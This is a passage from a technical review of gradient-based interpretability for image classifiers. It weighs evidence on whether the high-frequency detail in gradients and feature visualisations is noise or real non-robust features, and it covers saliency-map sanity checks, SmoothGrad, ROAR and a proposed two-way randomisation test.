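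The surrogate gives more support to the artefact view. It kept almost all of the original network's accuracy, and the total variation of its gradient maps was 31.5% lower on average across five networks. Two networks can agree closely on photographs and still have noticeably different gradients, because a photograph tests the output only at that image, while the gradient describes how the output changes in every direction away from it, including many that no photograph would test. If the aim is to explain behaviour on photographs, the part of the gradient that differs between the two networks may not matter. Herdt and colleagues left it to future work to check whether the surrogate's maps explain the original network.

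### Softened gates

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, also change only the backward pass. They attribute the high-frequency part of the gradient to hard decisions inside the network. A ReLU, the most common switching element in these networks, passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so in the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by exactly 1 or 0. A tiny change to the image can switch that factor from one to the other.

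Their method replaces the hard switch with a gradual one. With a cumulative normal curve and a temperature of 0.6, the gradual switch lets through 69% of the gradient at a value of 0.3 and 31% at −0.3, where the hard switch would let through 100% and 0%. The method also softens max-pooling, so that positions just below the maximum receive some gradient. The justification is that the gradual switch approximates the average of the hard switch over similar inputs, provided the values inside the network vary independently.

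The team then altered ordinary photographs in ten steps towards a chosen class. With the softened rule, ResNet50 images gained sharp, recognisable parts of the class, such as an ostrich's neck, eyes and beak, although the originals contained no ostrich. With the true gradient and the same settings, the changes were mostly noise. The procedure used no blurring, jitter or Fourier coordinates. The network's weights therefore contain readable structure that the hard switches obscure. This is the best evidence so far that smoothing can reveal structure already in the network instead of adding it to the image.

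The numerical results were more mixed. Across three networks and five measures of saliency maps, the softened rule did better than the gradient in 46 of 60 comparisons and worse in seven, with seven inconclusive. On ResNet50, the ascent version reduced Infidelity from 29.5 to 5.4, where Infidelity measures how far the output changes that a map predicts differ from those that occur. But its maps for different classes were more alike than those from gradient ascent. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because classes share visual features, which is plausible, but the readable structure may also be partly generic.

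A softened step also lacks the guarantee that comes with a preconditioner, since it may point downhill. Take a response with one input,

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(0.9 - 4x),$$

at $x = 0.3$. Only the first term is active, so the true gradient is 1. The softened rule gives $0.69 \times 1 + 0.31 \times (-4) \approx -0.54$ and moves $x$ the other way. The response first falls from 0.3 to 0.225, and then the second term switches on and raises it to 0.9 at $x = 0$. Here the softened rule found a feature just out of the gradient's reach. In another network it might find nothing, and an image made this way needs a separate check that the unit responds to it.

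### Filtering the finished gradient

FORGrad, a method by Muzellec and colleagues, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before making a saliency map, without changing the forward or backward pass. For each network and mapping method, they chose the cut-off with the best faithfulness score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs, then tested it on 1,280 others. The score is based on how the class probability changes as pixels are added to a blank image, or deleted from the photograph, in the map's order of importance.

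For ResNet50, filtering raised the score of plain gradient maps from 0.18 to 0.28, and that of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, from 0.23 to 0.37. Two methods that already scored 0.36 gained nothing. Scores on a different measure, μFidelity, hardly changed. The authors attribute this to the measure's bias towards high frequencies, because even random maps score better on it when they contain more fine detail. The first measure may have the opposite bias, towards coarse maps, so the gain is weaker evidence than it looks. The best cut-off also varied between networks and between methods, so no single frequency separates signal from noise.

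In a second, more direct test of whether the discarded part matters, Muzellec and colleagues used a filtered gradient to predict how small changes to the image would alter the output. The error was close to that of the full gradient and much smaller than with a gradient of zeros, shuffled values or random noise. They concluded that the high frequencies carry no information.

That conclusion holds only for the kinds of change they tested. In the earlier two-wave example with response $a + 4b$, suppose a filter removes the high-frequency wave $b$ from the gradient. If $a$ rises by 0.1, the full and filtered gradients both correctly predict a rise of 0.1. If $b$ rises by 0.1, the response rises by 0.4, but the filtered gradient predicts no change. A filtered gradient can therefore predict the effects of typical changes well and still miss the effect of an attacker deliberately altering $b$.

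### Noise that changes between training runs

Two runs of the same training procedure give different networks because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand examined how much of the gradient such networks share. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, to accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each test photograph, they computed the average gradient over the copies and the spread around it, then divided the overall size of the average by that of the spread.

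The ratio was 0.59 for ResNet18 and 0.44 for the much deeper ResNet101. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was between 0.44 and 0.56 for the three networks tested. Squaring these ratios shows that only about 15% to 25% of the energy in one network's gradient is common to all the runs. In smaller experiments on pictures of clothing, wider networks had more stable gradients, while extra depth, ReLUs and max-pooling made them less stable. Starting every copy from the same weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the images contributes too.

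However, the instability is not confined to high frequencies. Woerl and colleagues found that separate runs could highlight different regions of the same photograph, and for one picture of a golf ball the highlighted area barely overlapped with the average. Blurring cannot correct a map that highlights the wrong region. On ResNet18, even SmoothGrad combined with another method, Integrated Gradients, only reached 0.68.

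Averaging over networks removes this variation. The team also tried it on feature visualisation, maximising class scores with the average gradient of 20 ResNet18s and the default settings of a standard visualisation library. The images were often cleaner and showed more complete objects, but they were not qualitatively different from those made with one network. Differences between runs are therefore unlikely to explain most of how such images look. The test does not show how averaging would affect plain gradient ascent on pixels.

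Averaging over 20 networks also serves a different purpose from explaining a single network. Woerl and colleagues wanted to learn about the data, for example which features of a tissue sample predict a tumour's growth, so they could treat any quirk of a single network as noise. But someone who has to explain the one network that a hospital uses needs to know about its quirks.

### Imperceptible patterns that predict labels

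The most important evidence for real behaviour comes from an experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They built a training set in which only patterns invisible to people matched the labels:

1. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and pick a different target class, such as "cat".
2. Use the gradient of an ordinary trained classifier to make a small change to the pixels, so that the classifier answers "cat". A person still sees a dog.
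3. Store the altered photograph with the label "cat".
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result from scratch, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

Every image in the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. If the small changes were meaningless, the new network would learn nothing useful for classifying ordinary photographs. The table gives its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

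| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed targets is the harder test. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like would call each dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero. The new network reached 43.7%, although the visible features in its training set were all paired with the wrong labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

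Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They are useful, in that they correlate with the correct label, but not robust, because an attacker can break the correlation with a small change to the input. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanation methods that impose priors, citing *Feature Visualization* among others, "actually hide features that are 'meaningful' and predictive to standard models".

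### Why a useful pattern can look like noise

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple two-class model that makes the connection with metrics explicit. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of images, with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier takes the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, whose gradient with respect to $x$ is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

Suppose again that an image has one low-frequency and one high-frequency wave. Let the class averages be ±1 for the low wave and ±0.1 for the high one, and let their standard deviations be 1 and 0.1. High frequencies are weaker in real photographs too. Each wave alone would classify 84% of images correctly, because in both cases the average lies one standard deviation from zero. The variances are 1 and 0.01, so the gradient is

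$$\Sigma^{-1}\mu = (1/1,\; 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10).$$

The gradient is almost all high frequency when displayed as a picture. The classifier needs a large weight on the high wave because the wave is faint. The high wave is useful but non-robust, because an attacker can turn typical evidence for one class into typical evidence for the other by shifting this wave by 0.2, whereas the low wave needs a shift of 2.

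Now apply the preconditioner that the Fourier coordinates imitate, the covariance of the images. It turns the gradient into

$$\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu = \mu = (1, 0.1),$$

which is exactly the average image of the class. This is a strong argument for smoothing, because the result is what members of the class look like. But a viewer would conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the low wave, and a viewer of the raw gradient would conclude that it relies mainly on the high one. In fact the two waves count equally, which becomes visible only when each is measured in units of its own standard deviation, giving (1, 1). Smoothing corrects one misleading picture and produces another.

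The example shows that a correct, useful and stable gradient can look like static even without a stride or pooling layer. It cannot establish how much of a real gradient arises in the same way, because deep networks are not linear and photographs are not Gaussian.

### Shared features and bugs of a single network

Only some adversarial changes use a feature of the data. To identify them, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds. A change that also alters the copies' predictions probably exploits something that all the networks learned from the photographs. The researchers call a change a bug if it fools only the attacked network.

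Using a method Nakkiran proposed in 2019, they made changes that fooled one network while keeping the others' answers correct. When they repeated the relabelling experiment with these changes, the new networks scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about what guessing would give. A new network therefore learns nothing about photographs from bugs, although these bugs fooled the attacked network 98% of the time.

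Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95% of the time after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, whereas the bugs kept theirs only 4% of the time and usually went back to the correct one. Jitter and rotation in feature visualisation should therefore remove bugs and leave many non-robust features in place, so these transformations are easier to defend than a blur that weakens both. However, the networks in this test were trained with the same transformations, and the difference may be less clear in networks that were not.

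Which kind dominates depends on the size of the change. When each pixel value could move by at most 3/255 of its range, 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network had little effect on the copies. At 8/255, the figure was 0.2%. Plain activation maximisation moves pixels much further than that, so its images probably contain mostly shared features. However, the experiments didn't include changes that large or images that started from noise.

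This is compatible with the finding that most of a gradient's energy is specific to one run. If a quarter of the energy is shared, a small step along one network's gradient raises another network's response by about a quarter as much, on average, as it raises the first network's. If the two gradients were random directions in an image of 128 by 128 pixels, the step would have almost no effect on the second network. A search that takes many steps can build up the shared part even though each gradient looks mostly like noise.

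### Readable gradients in robust networks

Adversarial training makes a small change to each training image that increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. This discourages the network from relying on non-robust features. Networks trained this way have more readable gradients, and in 2019 Engstrom et al. and Santurkar et al. reported generating recognisable images from them with little or no smoothing.

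Ilyas and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks directly while building another pair of training sets. They changed the pixels of one photograph by gradient descent until a network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a second, unrelated photograph. With an adversarially trained network, the image came to resemble the second photograph, but with an ordinary network it still looked like the first. Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 and trained new networks on each set of images. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 84.5% after training on the adversarially trained network's images and 81.5% after training on the ordinary network's images. The ordinary network's images therefore contained nearly as much information about the classes, in a form that people cannot see.

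The Gaussian example accounts for the difference in appearance. Adversarial training replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the permitted attack grows. With $\lambda = 10$, the gradient becomes about (0.84, 0.73), so the ratio of high to low frequency drops from 10 to 0.87. The added multiple of the identity matrix makes the classifier treat faint waves as if they were less reliable. In effect, the L2 metric that limits the attacker becomes part of the classifier.

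In 2023, Srinivas and colleagues offered a more general explanation based on the data manifold, the thin region of image space that realistic images occupy. If a network's output hardly changes when an image leaves this region, the gradient is small in the directions that lead out of it, and so points mostly from one realistic image towards another. Adding static to an image moves it out of the region, so static should be faint in such a network's gradient.

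Robust networks also weaken the claim that architecture alone produces the noise. The adversarially trained ResNet50 that Herdt and colleagues examined has the same kind of strided layers as the ordinary one. Its maps had strong checkerboards at hidden layers but were smooth at the input, even before any correction. Its learned weights seem to cancel the pattern as the gradient travels back to the pixels, and nothing in ordinary training encourages this.

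A readable image from a robust network does not explain an ordinary one. The robust ResNet50 uses different features from the ordinary version and classifies 57.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.2%. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior over what the network learns. This has an advantage over a prior in the visualisation method because it changes the network itself, so the image can be both readable and faithful to that network.

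### Experiments that would settle the question

"Noise" can mean that a pattern is unhelpful to people, unstable between training runs, or irrelevant on natural images. Researchers who call the high frequencies noise often have evidence for one of these claims but conclude another.

Plain ascent images are clearly unhelpful to people, but the relabelled training sets show that we can't infer from this whether the network uses what they contain. Woerl and colleagues measured the stability of the gradient as a whole. Computing their ratio separately for each frequency band would show whether the fine detail varies more between runs than the coarse shapes. If the runs shared almost none of the fine detail, smoothing would remove mostly quirks of a single network.

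It is hardest to establish whether the high-frequency part matters on natural images. The surrogate networks and the filtered predictions suggest that much of the fine detail can be removed without harm, while the relabelling experiments show that some unreadable patterns are features of real photographs. But the relabelling experiments limited the size of the changes, not their frequency, so they do not prove that the useful patterns are high-frequency. The obvious next step is to repeat them with changes confined to frequencies above a chosen cut-off. If a network trained on those images still classified ordinary photographs well, a filter with that cut-off would be hiding features that matter. Accuracy near chance would mean that the filter hides little that matters in photographs, though it could still hide a weakness that an attacker might use.

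Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its own weights, removes many of the bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change needed to manipulate the features was 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore offers another test of the static in plain activation maximisation, which should fade in networks trained with it if the static consists of bugs and remain if it consists of non-robust features.

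## What the failures of saliency maps imply for smoothed images

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found that some of the clearest saliency maps depended very little on what the network had learned. People had preferred those maps because they looked cleaner than the raw gradient, and people often smooth feature visualisations for the same reason.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and compares the maps from before and after. They did this both cumulatively, from the output layer down towards the pixels, and one layer at a time. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it fits more than 95% of them. This network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If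 a photograph's map stays the same in these tests, it cannot explain what the network learned about the classes.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse heatmap. Guided backpropagation failed. It runs the ordinary backward pass but also sets every negative gradient to zero at each ReLU, which gives crisp, detailed pictures. These pictures barely changed when all the weights were random. When the model was trained on shuffled labels, they changed somewhat but still highlighted most of a handwritten 0. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

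Two other methods multiply a gradient by the photograph. One uses the plain gradient, and the other, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph. In both methods' maps, a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had random weights. The maps stayed similar to the original ones when the comparison ignored the signs of the values, but when it included them, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird's outline came from the photograph. For example, a black pixel with value zero gives a product of zero whatever the gradient is.

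### How an untrained filter finds edges

An edge detector uses a fixed formula to mark sharp changes in brightness, without training or a network. Adebayo and colleagues showed that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. It can pick out the parts of an object that seem relevant to its class, so a viewer who expects a map to trace a bird may take the edges as confirmation.

To explain the resemblance, they analysed a network with one random filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are switched on. Take a row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, 9 and a filter with weights −1, 3, −1. In the flat regions the filter's output is positive, so every ReLU is on and each pixel away from the ends has a gradient of $3-1-1=1$. At the last dark pixel the output is $-1+3-9=-7$, which switches that ReLU off. The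 gradients around the edge become

$$1,\; 2,\; -2,\; 2,\; 1.$$

The gradient marks the edge in the right place even though the filter is untrained. It is also correct, since it describes how the output responds to each pixel. A correct gradient can therefore trace an object's outline in a network that has learned nothing about objects.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why guided backpropagation gives such clear pictures. They proved that in a network with one layer of many random filters, followed by random output weights, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input photograph, whichever class is chosen. The true gradient of the same network looks like random noise.

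For example, suppose a patch of the image has two pixels with values (1, 0), and the filters (2, 1) and (2, −1) both respond to it. Let each filter occur twice, once with an output weight of +1 and once with −1. The true gradient adds the four contributions, which cancel to (0, 0). Guided backpropagation discards the two with negative output weights and returns (4, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. With many random filters, the average of those that respond to a patch also points towards the patch, and discarding the contributions with negative output weights keeps this average from cancelling out.

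Small filters matter too, because it takes fewer of them to cover the possible directions of a small patch. In one comparison, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer copy of the photograph than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons.

Trained filters respond to only some patches, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the photograph and often leaves out the background. The map looks as if it has found the important object, but on 10,000 photographs, switching to another class changed the maps far less than it changed the true gradient. The map also changed little when an adversarial example changed the network's answer from "panda" to "busby", a fur hat. Nie and colleagues got nearly the same picture after giving the final, fully connected layers random weights, so the convolutional layers select what appears in the map.

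The true gradient was noise in this network, but it traced edges in the single-filter network because every response there has an output weight of +1, so nothing cancels.

### Class scores can change without changing predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out a weakness in maximising class scores instead of probabilities. Add the same function $g(x)$ to the scores $S_i(x)$ of all classes. The probabilities stay the same, because

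$$\frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_i e^{S_i+g}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_i e^{S_i}},$$

but the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything. It could be a large bonus for resembling a teapot. Every class visualisation would then show a teapot, under any reasonable metric, although the network would label every image as it did before.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an altered VGG19. The network kept its predictions, but heatmaps based on the class scores highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class. Heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the same point for two networks that agree only near a given image.

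A simple remedy for feature visualisation is to maximise the class score minus the average of all the scores, which cancels the added function. This difference is also less prone than the probability to rise merely because other scores fall. With 1,000 classes, lowering one other score by 1 raises the difference by only 0.001.

The remedy may be unnecessary for an ordinary network. Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found that the sum of the ten class scores in a small trained classifier had almost no gradient at the images they examined. A shared function of the kind Srinivas and Fleuret describe could therefore have added little to the gradients there. Reinbold and Westermann suggest that the penalty on large weights during training had removed it. This evidence comes from one architecture, but the explanation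 should apply to many networks trained with such a penalty.

Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why ordinary gradients are readable at all if they could be arbitrary. They treat $e^{S_c(x)}$ as an unnormalised probability density over images of class $c$. Maximising the score finds the most probable image under this density, which need not show what distinguishes class $c$ from the others. They hypothesised that gradients are readable when the density resembles that of real photographs. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that makes the two densities more similar. The gradients became more structured, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. A more readable gradient can therefore come with a worse classifier, and may reflect what photographs look like more than how the network classifies them.

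### SmoothGrad blurs the function, not the picture

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over copies of the photograph with random Gaussian noise added. Because the average of a derivative is the derivative of the average,

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla a(x+z)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[a(x+z)\big],$$

where $z$ is the noise. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the true gradient of a different function, namely the unit's response averaged over all images near $x$. This function is a blurred version of $a$, but the blur mixes nearby images instead of nearby pixels.

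SmoothGrad and spatial smoothing give different results for a unit that sums its pixels with weights $w$. The unit's gradient is $w$ at every image, so SmoothGrad returns $w$ however much noise one adds, as Adebayo and colleagues note. If $w$ looks like static, so does the SmoothGrad map, whereas spatial smoothing would blur $w$. For the earlier two-wave response $a + 4b$, SmoothGrad gives (1, 4), while spatial smoothing gives (0.5, 0.04). SmoothGrad also leaves the gradient unchanged when the response is quadratic, because the gradient is then linear in the image and the noise averages out.

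SmoothGrad does have an effect where the gradient fluctuates from one image to the next. For example, in the single-input response $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$, the sine term changes the response by at most 0.1, but it makes the derivative, $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, swing between −4 and 6. Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies the sine term by $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004, so the averaged derivative is almost exactly 1 everywhere. A spatial filter could not do this, because a single input has no neighbouring pixels to blur.

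The two operations also affect a search differently. Spatial smoothing changes only the metric, so with an invertible filter the stationary points stay the same. Repeated SmoothGrad steps climb the blurred function and can stop somewhere else, as a search with jitter can. We can therefore infer little about Sobolev gradients or Fourier coordinates from evidence that SmoothGrad improves or worsens saliency maps.

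### Removing pixels and retraining

A saliency map ranks pixels by importance, so one can test it by removing the top-ranked pixels and measuring how far accuracy falls. But an image with missing pixels is unlike anything the network saw in training, which can itself lower accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the first drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the network.

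Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore removes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images and trains a new network from scratch. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. They tested 18 methods on three sets of photographs, removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each case. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did worse than the single gradient estimate it averages, despite requiring 15 times as many gradients.

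Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better than random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 3 and −3 in two noisy copies, while another has 1 and 1. Their scores are 0 and 1 under SmoothGrad, 9 and 1 under SmoothGrad-Squared, and 9 and 0 under VarGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared equals the variance plus the square of the ordinary average, so both variants give higher scores to pixels where the gradient fluctuates, whereas SmoothGrad averages the fluctuations away. The variants' success therefore doesn't support treating those fluctuations as noise.

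*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges two problems with ROAR, that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map and that accuracy may stay high because the remaining pixels contain the same information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if the region removed from bird images is always bird-shaped, the network can recognise a bird from the outline of the hole.

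The most relevant problem for smoothing is ROAR's bias towards blurred maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of birds. A retrained network classified 71.0% of the images correctly after they removed half the pixels at random, but only 28.2% after they removed half of each image as a single random rectangle. ROAR therefore scores the rectangle as a far better explanation, though neither method uses any information about a network.

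They then blurred finished saliency maps with a Gaussian and repeated the benchmark. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on a variant called ROAD in 78 of 81, though some improvements were small. But the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, guarantees that a fixed blur of a finished map cannot add information about the network. The improved scores therefore strengthen the earlier suspicion that part of FORGrad's gain came from a bias towards coarse maps, although FORGrad's test did not retrain the network.

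### What a randomisation test can prove

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result of a randomisation test depends on the images and the task. For a picture of a handwritten digit, an untrained network's map may highlight the digit because it is the only object there, and a trained network's map should highlight it because it determines the label. We would then expect a good method to produce similar maps for both networks.

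They built tasks in which the right answer is known and differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, each image joined two photographs from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group. They trained ResNet18 on this task to about 77% accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted both photographs with the untrained network but only the espresso with the trained one, so guided backpropagation passed the test.

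This is consistent with the findings of Nie and colleagues, who held the network fixed and changed the class. Yona and Greenfeld changed what the network had learned, which can alter the patches its convolutional filters let through. Guided backpropagation can reflect which patches get through without being able to show why a network prefers one class to another. Yona and Greenfeld do not claim that guided backpropagation is a good method, and they conclude that the tests may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

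Even a method that returned fresh random static for every network would pass the randomisation test, because no two of its maps would be alike. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map may change simply because it has become noisier. In 2023, Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative maps with no correlation between pixels score well on such tests. They also found that randomising the upper layers tends to leave strongly active channels with a large influence on the output, so even a faithful map should change only partly. Hedström and colleagues have since proposed versions of the test that average out noise or measure how much more complex a map becomes when the weights are randomised.

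Researchers still use the original test, sometimes to support stronger claims than it can justify. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of vision transformer, finds little similarity between maps before and after randomisation, and infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result rules out a map that ignores the weights, but random noise would also pass the test.

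Other current work turns a faithfulness score into a training target. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network to draw saliency maps that maximise the area under the insertion curve, while the classifier stays fixed. To compute this curve, one starts with a blurred photograph, restores its pixels in the map's order of importance, and records how quickly the classifier's original output returns. The maps also passed the randomisation test and did well on two other measures. Optimising the curve is sensible if it measures what one wants to know, but a high score on it is then no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. The score also depends on the choice of blur, because the blur defines what it means for a pixel to be missing.

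### From copied photographs to copied priors

Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass at every ReLU and discards values that would have cancelled others, whereas smoothing with a fixed metric leaves the backward pass alone and applies the same linear operation to its result. If that operation is invertible, the true gradient can in principle be recovered exactly, so any change in the weights that alters the gradient also alters the smoothed gradient. The failure of guided backpropagation is therefore not direct evidence against smoothing.

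An image made from noise can reproduce its prior, even though it has no input photograph to reproduce. For a unit with response $w \cdot x$, a smoothed search from a blank image gives a multiple of $M^{-1}w$. If the weights are random, with equal strength at every frequency on average, the image has the frequency balance of $M^{-1}$. If the metric is chosen to match the frequency balance of photographs, the image would have soft, cloud-like patches of brightness even though the unit has learned nothing. MACO and VITAL take even more from photographs.

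The information-theoretic argument of Song and colleagues applies only partly to smoothed images. Blurring one gradient adds no information about the network. But a search takes many steps, and each smoothed step leads to an image that a search with unsmoothed gradients might never have reached. The network's gradient at that image can contain new information. Smoothing can therefore help a search find what a unit responds to, which blurring a finished saliency map cannot do.

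### A two-way test

A randomisation test for feature visualisation needs to change the weights with the metric fixed and, separately, change the metric with the weights fixed, as described earlier. The two-wave example shows why changing the weights alone is not enough. Suppose one unit has the response $a + 4b$ and another has $4a + b$, where $a$ is the low-frequency wave and $b$ the high-frequency one. The table gives the ratio $b/a$ in the image after one step from a blank start, with the same smoothing factors as before, 1/2 and 1/100.

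| Response | Plain metric | Smoothed metric |
|---|---|---|
| $a + 4b$ | 4 | 0.08 |
| $4a + b$ | 0.25 | 0.005 |

Swapping the weights changes the ratio by a factor of 16 under either metric, so both methods would pass a test that altered only the weights. Swapping the metric changes it by a factor of 50. Both smoothed images are almost entirely low-frequency, even though the units have opposite preferences. The images contain a real difference between the units, but their overall look comes mainly from the metric.

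The signs of the waves behave differently. If the first response were $a - 4b$, the high wave would appear upside down under both metrics, because a positive filter never reverses a wave. In this linear case, the arrangement of the waves comes from the weights alone, and the metric affects only their strengths. A deep network may break this rule if different metrics lead to different maxima. A full test should therefore compare the strength and arrangement of each frequency band separately, for example like this:

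1. Fix the optimiser, the random transformations and the limit on image size. Give all coordinates a shared step length, since Adam would otherwise mix its own effect with that of the metric.
2. For each metric, make images from the trained network, from a copy trained with a different random seed, from one trained on shuffled labels, and from one with random weights.
3. For each network, repeat this with the plain metric, several strengths of Sobolev smoothing, and a metric that imitates photographs. Continue each search until the gradient is close to zero, so that slow progress does not look like a different result.
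4. Repeat every case from several starting images, to learn how much the images vary when neither the weights nor the metric changes.

If the shapes remain when the metric changes but disappear when the weights change, they are good candidates for something the network learned. Shapes that appear even with random weights come from the method or the architecture. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs would add a case with a known answer, because an image for "espresso" from their trained network should contain coffee and no baboon.

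Some of the studies in earlier sections ran parts of this test. The layer-by-layer randomisation in *Feature Accentuation* gave a good result for the first half, but that method starts from a photograph, so the result doesn't show what a search from noise would produce. The experiment with contaminated references for VITAL and the comparisons between pixel, Fourier and MACO coordinates belong to the second half, though most of those comparisons also changed the transformations.

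### Recovering the objective from the image

Reinbold and Westermann ran a cleaner version of the second half in a study with a different aim, which was to work out from a finished visualisation which channels the search had been maximising. Their method relies on the fact that the objective's gradient should be zero at a maximum. Suppose one channel has the gradient (3, 0) at the finished image and another has (−3, 0). Neither is at a maximum alone, but their sum has zero gradient, so the search was probably maximising an equal mixture of the two. With hundreds of channels, a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, finds the mixture whose gradient is closest to zero.

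The objective also included a factor that rewards an image for activating the chosen channels without activating the others. The researchers made images for 300 objectives in a 512-channel layer of GoogLeNet, half of them single channels and half random mixtures. Each search took 3,000 steps of Adam and 500 of a second optimiser, far more than most published visualisations use. The recovered mixture was typically about 10 degrees from the true one. Reading off which channels the image activated gave an error of about 45 degrees, because an image made for one channel usually activates many others.

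They then repeated the experiment on GoogLeNet and on a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, using three sets of coordinates for each. The first used pixels, the second used Fourier waves, and the third scaled the waves to favour low frequencies, as *Feature Visualization* recommends. Image quality changed notably, but the accuracy of the recovered objectives did not.

The earlier mathematics predicts this, because the stationary points are the same in all three sets of coordinates. The result also suggests that the searches came close to stationary points but still produced different-looking images. Smoothing therefore seems to have led the search to a different maximum instead of only speeding it up, which supports the view of smoothing as a prior. The evidence would be stronger with a measure of how much the images vary between random starts within one set of coordinates. Adam may also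 account for part of the difference.

The recovery failed for large layers when the researchers dropped the factor that discourages other channels. With more than 256 GoogLeNet channels, most of the recovered mixtures were at right angles to the true ones. The method also needs the gradients of the same network that made the image. Reinbold and Westermann expected that an image optimal for one network would not be optimal for another, and might not even be close, unless one first made the objective less sensitive to high frequencies and noise.

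No people took part in the study. A person looking at a visualisation can't see the network's gradients and has to rely on shapes, colours and textures, which changed with the choice of coordinates. A computer may be able to recover the same channel equally well from static and from a clear picture of dog ears, but only the picture suggests anything to a viewer, and that suggestion could be wrong. The study shows that the choice of coordinates need not destroy the information about the objective, but it provides no evidence that people can read that information, or that they read it more accurately from the better-looking image.

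## Do the images help people predict the model?

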